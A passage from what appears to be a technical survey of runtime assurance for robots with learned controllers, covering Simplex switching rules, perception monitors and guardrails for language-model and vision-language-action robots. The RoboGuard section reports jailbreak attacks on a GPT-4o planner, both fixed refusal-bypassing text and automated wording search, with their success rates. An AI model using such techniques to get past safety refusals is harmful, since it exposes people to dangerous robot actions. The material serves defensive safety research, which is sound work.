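Miller and colleagues propose to learn the switching rule by reinforcement learning. The program earns a reward, for example 1 point for each step under the untrusted controller. A reward *k* steps in the future counts only γᵏ as much as one now, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly less than 1. Entering an unsafe state costs

*r*_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where *r*_max is the largest reward for a single step and *n* is the number of states. All the rewards that the program could ever earn add up to at most *r*_max/(1 − γ). If a fixed rule leads to an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than *n* steps, before any state repeats. Even after discounting, the penalty is therefore larger than all possible rewards, and the total is negative. It follows that if the best rule has a total of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule earns more.

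The theorem applies to the best possible rule for a system with finitely many states, and the experiments depart from it in two ways. First, a trained neural network may not be the best rule. Second, Miller and colleagues replaced *n* with the number of steps in a training run, because the theorem's penalty is impractically large for a realistic system. With γ = 0.995 and a million states, it has more than 2,000 digits. The replacement gives a penalty of about 1,500 for 400 steps, but it doesn't account for failures after the run ends.

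They compared the learned rule with a look-ahead based on reachable sets, in 100 random simulations of each scenario. In every scenario, one or more vehicles followed a leader:

| Scenario | Untrusted controller in use, learned rule | Reachable-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a straight road | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle that steers | 57% | 7% |
| Vehicle that steers, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 89% | 48% |
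| Four followers | 47% | 54% |

Neither rule caused a failure in these tests. The learned rule used the untrusted controller more in three of the five scenarios. It was also faster, taking 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachable-set rule took almost 900 milliseconds for the four followers.

In a separate set of single runs, the reachable-set rule allowed one safety violation, by the car on a straight road. Miller and colleagues explain such failures with their first counterexample. But they say they used the recoverable set for this scenario, and they prove that set safe for any starting state inside it. The car may have started outside the set, or the software may have contained an error.

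They list SOTER as safe but not optimal, which is fair. Their claim that Black-Box Simplex is safe only if every safe state is also recoverable is harder to justify. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues doesn't require this condition, because the decision module accepts only plans that stay safe forever.

### Comparing switching rules

Most papers test a rule on their own robot with their own measures, so their results are hard to compare. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *RTAEval*, offer a Python toolkit that runs different rules on the same scenario. The user supplies the vehicles, both controllers, the unsafe sets and the switching rule. The toolkit then reports:

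- how long each decision takes;
- how close the vehicle comes to the unsafe set and to other vehicles;
- the shortest time to collision, assuming that nobody changes course;
- how much of the time each controller is in charge, and how often control changes hands.

Keeping the untrusted controller in charge for more of the time counts in a switching rule's favour only if the rule is also safe. In the learned-switching experiments, a rule based on simple simulation kept that controller in charge of the car for 66% to 70% of the time but broke the safety limit in two of the three runs.

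Decisions based on reachability quickly become slower as the system gets more complex. For one car on a straight road, a decision took 0.07 milliseconds with simple simulation and 1.71 with reachable sets. With ten aircraft in two dimensions, a decision for each aircraft took 50 milliseconds with simple simulation and 114 with reachable sets, but the simulated aircraft needed a new decision every 50 milliseconds. The toolkit does not yet handle safety filters.

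### What aviation certification asks for

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, which describes how to use runtime assurance to keep an aircraft's complex functions within safe bounds. The standard is voluntary, so an aviation authority still decides whether to accept it as part of the case for approving a particular aircraft.

In aviation, the *assurance level* of a piece of software determines how much evidence its developers must produce. The level depends on the harm a failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures that do not affect safety. Runtime assurance can justify a lower level for the advanced controller because the decision module and the safe controller catch its mistakes. Those two components then need the level that matches the severity of the accident they prevent.

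Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a learned controller makes a potentially fatal mistake every 100 hours. The safe controller and switching rule together can then miss at most one in ten million of these mistakes. This assumes that they fail independently of the learned controller. A faulty sensor that misled both sides at once would invalidate the estimate.

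Guidance on learned components is still developing. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, list the main documents for civil aviation:

| Body | Document | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Concept paper, Issue 2 (2024), on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them | Published guidance |
| EASA | Concept paper, Issue 03 (2026), which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Proposed |
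| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) | First version |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies | ARP6983 / ED-324, a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI | In development |

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that these documents and research on runtime assurance describe the same pattern, in which an independently designed monitor checks the learned component against hard limits and a person keeps oversight. In aviation, a concept paper and a roadmap are not binding rules and the joint standard is unfinished, so their summary goes too far when it states that official guidance in aviation and other fields now "requires" this pattern. Grosvenor and colleagues themselves write that the documents do not form a single certification regime. They also have an interest in the pattern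 because their company built its own system around it.

A company that wanted to certify a SOTER drone would also have to decide which software belongs to the safe side. The decision module is generated code, so the company would need evidence that either the compiler or its output is correct. The module looks up its answers in a table that other software calculated before the flight, so an error in that software could put the switching boundary in the wrong place even if the program that flies the drone has no faults.

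## What happens when the robot misperceives its surroundings?

A robot can pass every SOTER check and still hit an obstacle that its detector has missed. Suppose the delivery robot drives down a corridor at a steady 3 metres per second. The corridor ends at a wall 20 metres ahead, and a cardboard box stands 5 metres ahead. The neural network that detects obstacles finds the wall but misses the box. With a decision period of 0.1 seconds, the safe controller should take over 3.53 metres from the nearest obstacle, but the time-to-failure test never returns true:

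| Time | True distance to the box | Nearest obstacle in the state estimate | Time-to-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 m | 20.0 m | False |
| 0.5 s | 3.5 m | 18.5 m | False, although the safe controller should take over |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 17.0 m | False, although the robot can no longer stop in time |
| 1.67 s | 0 m | 15.0 m | False, at the moment of the collision |

The two controllers and the decision module work as designed. A more cautious safe controller would not help, because it would read the same state estimate, which contains no box.

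SOTER assumes that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds, and a programmer can allow for a small sensor error by subtracting it from every reading. The missed box makes the reading wrong by 15 metres, and a robot that subtracted 15 metres every time could hardly use its advanced controller indoors. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Perception Simplex* that earlier Simplex designs allowed for uncertain positions and speeds but not for gross perception failures like this one, which recur in the investigation reports on fatal crashes of automated vehicles.

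### A second detector that engineers can verify

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex pattern to perception. A *mission layer* contains the ordinary self-driving software with its neural networks, and a *safety layer* contains a simpler obstacle detector. If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the neural networks missed and the vehicle could hit, the safety layer brakes the vehicle to a stop.

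The second detector can be simple because avoiding a collision takes less information than driving. Bansal and colleagues show that the detector does not have to classify obstacles, because a car that stays out of the total area covered by obstacles avoids each one. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath, so a map seen from above is enough.

They chose an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which groups the points a lidar measures on obstacles. It contains no neural network and can process a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small embedded computer.

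Engineers can also work out which obstacles this algorithm always finds. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derives the limits from the geometry of the lidar beams, using sensor values from a public dataset of Waymo's self-driving cars. In simplified form, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller.

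This condition leads to a speed limit. Suppose that *k* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.05 metres for the delivery robot's lidar. The robot must not drive so fast that it would already have had to brake before detection is certain. SOTER's switching formula then gives these limits:

| Lowest obstacle the robot may meet | Distance within which detection is certain | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 5 m | 3.70 m/s |
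| 0.15 m | 2 m | 2.08 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 1 m | 1.27 m/s |

At 3 metres per second, the robot would stop for a box 30 centimetres high, but it might hit one 15 centimetres high. Someone therefore has to set a minimum obstacle height. Bansal and colleagues suggest that road rules could help, for example by requiring every vehicle and structure on the road to be more than 10 centimetres tall.

The guarantee also requires the obstacle to be within the lidar's range and its surface to be too large to fit between two beams. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the method to an air taxi, treats detection as certain only if two neighbouring beams hit the obstacle, although one is sometimes enough. The original analysis covers obstacles with flat sides, like boxes. The lidar must work, and messages between the layers must arrive on time.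 The obstacle must also stand still or move away from the vehicle, so the proof does not show that the vehicle can stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road, even though the detector may well find them.

### Letting the two layers cooperate

A safety layer that can only stop the vehicle also stops it when there is no danger, for example because of a car parked close to its lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by letting information flow both ways between the layers.

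In one approach, the safety layer sends the position of the missed obstacle to the driving software and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan and stops the vehicle only if that plan is also unsafe. The vehicle stays safe as long as this check never accepts an unsafe action and a safe stop is always available.

The safety layer uses lane boundaries from a learned lane detector to decide how to respond to obstacles. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest. Designers of safety systems normally avoid relying on unverified information, so Bansal and colleagues derive a rule for when it is acceptable. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. The safety layer may use a learned output only if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it.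 If the safety layer used an output that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, one fault could make both the safety layer and that detector miss the same obstacle.

This rule protects the vehicle when the learned obstacle detector fails and the lane detector works. Suppose that both fail, so that the network misses a box and the lane detector places it in the neighbouring lane. Perception Simplex would brake, because it ignores lanes. Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle and might hit the box. Bansal and colleagues count this case as outside the guarantee of both designs, since a vehicle with wrong lane information is in danger anyway. They also calculate the probability of an unsafe outcome when both functions fail:

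| Design | Probability of an unsafe outcome | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 0.56 |
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 0.92 |

Here *f*₁ is the probability that the lane fault leads directly to unsafe driving, *f*₂ is the probability that an uncorrected missed obstacle does so, and *f*₃ is the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The values in the last column are illustrative. The added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, only if *f*₃ is small or both functions rarely fail together. In their test vehicle, one end-to-end driving model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a single bad input might corrupt both.

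They tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and scenario. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
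| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops. But the simulations had clear daylight, no traffic and motionless obstacles. Bansal and colleagues also assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the tests leave out the case in which Synergistic Simplex is weaker.

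Replanning was tested separately in another simulator, nuPlan, because the driving model in CARLA could not accept new constraints. The vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Replanning helps only if the planner starts to change lanes before the vehicle enters the zone where the safety layer must brake. The two links have not yet been tested together in one vehicle.

### Monitoring the conditions instead of the answer

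A simple geometric algorithm can detect an obstacle in the road, but no comparably simple algorithm can find a runway in a camera image. For tasks like finding a runway, engineers can monitor whether the network is within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which a component is specified to work, such as daylight, dry weather and a marked runway. If the robot leaves these conditions, the monitor can trigger the safe controller even though it cannot check the network's output directly.

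Much of this research uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), it estimates the aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Small details in the image can cause failures. In one simulation in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the aircraft left the runway, but it taxied successfully from the same starting point when the researchers covered a runway marking with a patch.

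A person cannot easily write down all the conditions that confuse such a network. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, therefore learn the monitor from simulations, using VerifAI, the search tool that also tested ULGEN:

1. A short program describes the range of situations. For TaxiNet, it varies the time from 6 am to 6 pm, the clouds and rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The simulator runs many samples.
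2. Engineers select the data that the aircraft could measure reliably in operation. The weather and the time of day are suitable. The camera image and the network's output may not be, because they could be wrong at exactly the moment when the monitor is needed.
3. Software cuts each run into short windows and labels each window by what happened afterwards, for example whether the aircraft strayed too far within the next *n* steps. The number *n* must cover the time that the fallback needs to act.
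4. A learning algorithm produces a monitor that predicts the label from the selected data.

The length of the windows matters too. The aircraft may recover from a short patch of skid marks but leave the runway after a long one, so a single image is not always enough for a prediction.

The selected data may also contain too little information to predict the outcome. Two runs can have the same weather and time of day, yet only one ends off the runway. Any monitor that uses only these data must either raise a *false alarm* in the harmless run or *miss* the failure in the other. Torfah and colleagues resolve such conflicts in the data before learning begins, but this does not restore the missing information. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a framework that improves its monitors with counterexamples, cases that the current monitor gets wrong.

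Learned boundaries can also be implausible. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used simulations to learn the operating conditions of an obstacle detector for automated parking. For one combination of light and sun angle, their printed rules permit fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, but not when visibility is better. A rule like this more likely reflects a quirk of the simulated data than a real property of the detector, and engineers should check for such rules before using the monitor.

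#### From an alarm to a safe stop

A monitor protects an aircraft only if its alarm leaves enough time for the fallback to work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a simulated aircraft that must stay within 6 metres of the centreline and can brake to a stop after an alarm. The researchers began to degrade the camera image between 13 and 19 seconds into a run, for example by darkening it, and the degradation reached full severity within 5 seconds. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested the system on 900 more.

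With a risk tolerance of 5%, the monitor raised almost no false alarms. In more than 80% of the runs in which it triggered the fallback, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. In the rest, the network's estimate was probably wrong, but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway.

A gentler fallback slows the aircraft a little each time the monitor detects a bad image, until the camera produces a good one. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports simulations in which the aircraft left the runway under TaxiNet alone but stayed on it with this fallback. The extra computation reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 updates per second.

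These results concern steering only. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets a limit of 2 metres from the centreline and explicitly leaves out obstacles on the runway, so a taxiing aircraft would need separate protection against them.

### Three kinds of monitor on a landing aircraft

Researchers use the words for such monitors inconsistently. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose a division into three kinds and test one of each on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

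- An *ODD monitor* checks whether the system is working under its specified conditions. Theirs compares the aircraft's position and tilt with the permitted approach path, using sensors other than the camera.
- An *out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data. Theirs measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects extreme values.
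- An *out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor* looks for signs that this particular network is making a mistake. Theirs records the network's internal values during correct detections in training and rejects later detections whose values fall outside those ranges.

The distinction between the last two matters because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and still fail on a familiar one.

Dario and colleagues used 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The table converts their results to 1,000 images. Its last column follows from the others:

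| Monitors in use | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the wrong answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement one another, and each does catch errors that the others miss, but the benefit is small. The monitors caught 97 wrong answers by rejecting 408 of every 1,000 images, and rejecting 408 at random would have caught about 82. The answers that reached the aircraft were wrong almost as often as they would have been without the monitors. Only the OMS monitor did much better than chance, since 38% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

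Some of the errors may be minor, because Dario and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless the predicted outline closely matched the true one. They also kept the monitors simple on purpose. Even so, they write that a system with these monitors would reject too many correct answers to be usable in a safety-critical aircraft.

They then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 816 of every 1,000 images. The OOD monitor caught all these errors by rejecting every image, which is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land. The OMS monitor caught only 47, possibly because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 386 images, and the two monitors together caught only 112 of these errors. Such a blur hardly changes an image's overall brightness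 or colour, but it can hide the runway's edges.

### Why a good test record is not a proof

SOTER's theorem covers every command that the advanced controller could issue. A learned monitor comes with a weaker kind of evidence, namely how often it was right on a sample of cases. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains how to turn such a sample into a bound on the monitor's error rate with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a monitor misses a share *p* of *n* independent test cases, then with 95% confidence its true miss rate is at most

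*p* + √(ln 20 / (2*n*)).

For 900 cases, the second term is 4.1 percentage points, so the miss rate could still be about 4% even with no misses in the record. A tighter formula for records with no misses lowers that limit to 0.3%. The aviation example in the previous section allowed one miss in ten million. Showing that the miss rate is that low would take about 30 million independent cases with no misses.

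The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same range of situations as the tests. The failure detector in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* shows how this assumption can fail. On a runway with yellow lines, TaxiNet made errors and the detector predicted them poorly, because no runway in the training data had yellow lines. More tests on runways without yellow lines would have tightened the bound without revealing the problem.

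Designers can choose which kind of error they prefer. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) build a monitor that overestimates risk on purpose. In their example, an aircraft approaches a runway with vehicles on the ground. Software learns from simulations how likely each vehicle movement is, and stores each probability as a range, such as 5% to 20%, instead of a single number. The monitor then calculates the highest risk possible within these ranges. This makes the monitor cautious as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, but it usually causes more false alarms.

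Skurka and colleagues add that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it has only sensor readings, not the vehicles' true positions.

### Reasoning about what the monitor cannot observe

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that if the decision module knows the state only approximately and judges each proposed command with a statistical test, engineers may have to repeat the safety proof when they replace the advanced controller.

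Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. The old advanced controller proposes one command per step. Its replacement proposes another command whenever the test rejects one. If *k* proposals in a row are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The test is the same as before, but the risk is much higher. If the test always made the same error on every proposal, retrying would add no risk, but engineers cannot usually count on that.

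#### Certifying the whole set of commands

Wan and colleagues propose a condition called *setwise soundness*. The decision module first computes the set of all commands it will accept, and engineers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. The advanced controller can then retry any number of times without exceeding this limit, because it can only choose from the set. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible advanced controller, the probability that the module accepts an unsafe command equals the probability that the set contains one. To conclude that the robot itself is safe, engineers also need a proven safe controller and must ensure that no command can bypass the decision module.

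One way to build the set is to accept only commands that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor data. Suppose the delivery robot is moving towards a wall at 3 metres per second, and its sensors place it between 3.4 and 3.8 metres away. SOTER's test requires 3.53 metres at that speed. The middle of the range, 3.6 metres, would pass, but the robot could be only 3.4 metres from the wall, so the safe controller must take over.

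The ranges have to be reliable for all the state's numbers at once. If a state has 13 numbers, each with an independent 95% chance of falling within its range, the chance that all 13 do is only 51%.

SOTER's rule already avoids the retry problem because it allows for every possible command, but it still needs an accurate state estimate. Wan and colleagues treat the classic Simplex design as the special case in which the state is known exactly.

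#### A limit for every decision module

Their second result concerns two situations that look similar to the sensors. In one, the corridor is clear and full speed is safe. In the other, it contains a box and full speed is unsafe. The result is

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the probability that the decision module allows full speed when the box is there, β is the probability that it forbids full speed when the corridor is clear, and δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If engineers want the robot to use full speed in 90% of clear corridors, β is 0.1, and the limits are:

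| Sensor data (δ) | Lowest possible chance of allowing full speed towards the box (α) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.89 | 1% |

No algorithm can do better with the same data. Engineers can still make the robot safe by keeping boxes out of the corridor, limiting the robot to a speed that is safe in both situations (as Perception Simplex does), or handing over to a safe controller that can handle both. A better sensor instead helps by increasing δ.

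The work is an early manuscript, marked "Draft v0.5", with no sign of peer review. It reports no experiments and relies on an unpublished companion paper for some of the quantitative questions. The retry calculation and the proof of the inequality are short enough to check by hand, and both hold under their stated assumptions. The claim that testing commands one by one is "widely used" has less support, because the draft names no robot or product that does it. The draft also assumes that engineers can compute which commands are safe in each state and build a set of possible states that reliably contains the true one. For the box in the corridor, that set would have to include states with obstacles that the detector never reported.

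## Can the pattern protect robots driven by language and vision models?

A lidar could have detected the cardboard box in the corridor because a box is a physical obstacle, but robots that follow instructions in ordinary language can also do harm without hitting anything. Two kinds of model control these robots. A *language-model planner* turns an instruction such as "take this cup to room 3" into a list of actions, which ordinary robot software carries out. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to motion, such as small movements of a robot arm.

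A language or vision model can serve as the advanced controller in a Simplex design. SOTER's theorem does not depend on the kind of program used as the advanced controller, so the delivery robot's switching distance from a wall stays the same when a language model drives the robot.

Other safe sets are harder to define. Suppose the robot carries a cup past a laptop. It can safely tilt an empty cup but not a full one, even though its position and speed are the same in both cases. A designer can add the cup's contents to the state and require a full cup to stay upright. The theorem still applies, but the decision module needs information about the cup's contents, which often only a learned model can supply. Privacy rules raise the same difficulty, because whether the robot may enter a room depends on who is inside.

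Some researchers train the safety filter itself to recognise such harms. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that learn from camera images both how a scene will change and which outcomes are bad. One such filter stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also stopped it from lifting the bag. A filter like this can represent "do not spill", but the boundary of its safe set comes from a trained network, so engineers cannot check it as they would a braking formula.

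### Checking a language model's plan

*Linear temporal logic* expresses rules about the order of events, such as "never enter the store room". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used it to constrain robots that plan with language models. Engineers typically had to list the constraints for such systems by hand. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, instead generate the constraints while the robot works. Their system, RoboGuard, has four steps:

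1. Before the mission, a designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm others" and "respect privacy", and describes the actions the robot can take.
2. During the mission, mapping software maintains a graph of the places the robot can reach and the objects it has detected.
3. A second language model, called the *root of trust*, reads the rules and the graph but never receives the user's instructions. It reasons step by step and writes formulas such as G(¬goto(room_3)), which means "never go to room 3".
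4. Conventional software turns the formulas into a finite-state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan breaks a formula, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

The constraints change as the robot explores. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula that stopped the robot from driving at them.

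Ravichandran and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o as the planner and tried seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit. With ten wordings and three simulated settings, this gave 210 trials for each method of attack:

| Method | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed text designed to get past the planner's refusals | 82.3% | 0.9% |
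| Automated search for wording that works | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated search with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard allowed every harmless task. On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

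#### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last step always produces a plan that satisfies the formulas. But the trusted side also includes the root-of-trust model, which was GPT-4o again, and a learned object detector that helps build the map. The theorem does not show that either is right. If the root-of-trust model omits a formula about room 3, the conventional software will approve a plan to enter that room as long as the plan satisfies the other formulas.

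The failures in the tests came from this part of the system. Some scenes required the root-of-trust model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the simulated office building, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making the model's output more random raised it to 25.7%.

A formula can also be valid and fail to prevent the harm. To keep the robot from blocking an exit, the root-of-trust model's instructions suggest a formula of this form:

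G(goto(exit) → F(¬goto(exit))).

The formula requires that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it later does something other than go there. Driving to the exit and then sending the user a report satisfies the formula, because sending a report is a different action, but the robot is still parked in front of the exit. A better formula would refer to the robot's position as well as its actions.

RoboGuard also cannot replace a fast collision check. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places it in a reasoning loop that runs about once a second. The delivery robot covers 3 metres in that time. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may not suit hazards that depend on how the robot moves. A robot would therefore need a separate module for its motion, like the one below the planner in SOTER's drone.

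### Filtering a vision-language-action model

A VLA outputs movements instead of a readable plan, so its guard has to work on the movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety filter called AEGIS to a VLA that controls a robot arm. Keeping the arm away from every object would stop it from picking anything up. AEGIS therefore gives an image and the instruction to a separate vision-language model, which identifies the most important obstacle, such as a red milk carton.

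A learned detector then finds the named object in the image. Depth measurements give the object's position, and software fits an ellipsoid around it. At every step, the filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second ellipsoid around the gripper. The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes. When the arm could both move and rotate its gripper, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unprotected arm often knocked over obstacles that then got in its way. In the group of longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

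Their theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle if AEGIS identifies the right object and the ellipsoids enclose both the object and the gripper. AEGIS does not ensure these conditions. To remove stray measurements, its software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the measured object. Some of those points may belong to the object, so the ellipsoid can be too small even when the vision-language model identifies the right object.

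#### Moving hazards and the rest of the arm

AEGIS guards only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock something over. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the design to five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. The new filter also tracks the hazard with a camera as it moves. The simulations covered one motionless hazard condition and five moving ones, with 624 episodes for each:

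| System | Hazard disturbed | Robot touched hazard | Task completed without disturbing the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 65.6% | 53.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% | 44.9% |
| Five-ellipsoid filter | 27.3% | 13.2% | 50.4% |

"Disturbed" includes any unplanned movement of the hazard by more than 1 millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without.

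Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception, and the rest to the unguarded parts of the arm. Agarwal's tests suggest that other causes matter too. Even when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and position, the robot disturbed the hazard in 14.4% of episodes with the five-ellipsoid filter. The filter uses an approximate model of how the arm's links move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded.

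The five-ellipsoid filter also has no safe controller. If no command satisfies all its constraints, the software carries out the VLA's original command, whereas a Simplex design would switch to its backup. Agarwal therefore presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result and does not claim to guarantee the complete system's safety around moving hazards. Stopping the arm would often be better, although a moving hazard could still hit it.

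*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for these models, builds on a filter that handles the same difficulty with a *slack variable*, which lets the filter break a constraint but adds a penalty for doing so. The calculation then always has an answer, but the answer may be unsafe. The benchmark's own filter adjusts a whole sequence of movements together, because VLAs usually plan several steps at once. In a real-world test, it steered an arm round a bottle and the arm completed its task.

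#### When the filter guards the wrong object

The trusted side of both arm filters contains learned models that choose and locate the hazard. In 6 of 624 episodes, the model in Agarwal's system produced a plausible but wrong description, and the filter guarded the wrong object. The overall collision rate was the same with corrected descriptions, so that rate alone would not have shown the errors.

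*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter that uses the VLA's own attention, the internal values that indicate which parts of an image most influence its output. This reduces the need for a separate model to choose the hazard, but it could make the filter and the VLA fail together. If the VLA gives no weight to a glass in the robot's path, the filter may have no constraint to protect it. Bansal and colleagues designed their dependency rule for Synergistic Simplex to prevent this kind of failure.

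All these filters use meaning mainly to decide which object to avoid. They do not represent what would happen if the robot tipped a full cup without hitting anything. *Your Model Already Knows* describes work by Brunke and colleagues that also uses barrier functions to enforce constraints based on meaning. A language model generates those constraints, so the guarantee again depends on whether the model interprets the scene correctly.

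### What the filter does to the model's performance

A VLA learns from recorded demonstrations, and a filter can push the robot into situations those recordings do not contain. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm higher than in the training data. The VLA then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task, even though the arm had avoided the obstacle.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, address this by changing the demonstrations, not the filter. They keep the total number of demonstrations the same but record the task along varied paths, such as curves and paths shifted left or right. If they know where obstacles will be, they can also record several ways round them. In tests on a real arm, the robot completed its task safely in up to 90% of episodes, compared with 0% for models trained on ordinary demonstrations.

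They support the method with a short proof about the states in which the robot finds itself. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, *p*ᵥ the distribution in the varied ones and *p*_F the distribution when the robot runs with a filter. TV is *total variation distance*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If varied demonstrations make up a share β of the data, then

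TV((1 − β)*p*₀ + β*p*ᵥ, *p*_F) ≤ (1 − β)TV(*p*₀, *p*_F) + β TV(*p*ᵥ, *p*_F).

So if *p*ᵥ is closer to *p*_F than *p*₀ is, adding varied demonstrations brings the training data closer to what the robot will encounter. The proof treats *p*_F as fixed, but retraining changes how the robot moves, which changes *p*_F. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

Huang and colleagues also discuss braking along the path the model has already chosen. This keeps the robot in familiar states but cannot steer it around an obstacle on that path. Engineers can therefore add a filter without retraining the VLA, but they may have to retrain it for the protected robot to do useful work.

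### An agenda built around Simplex

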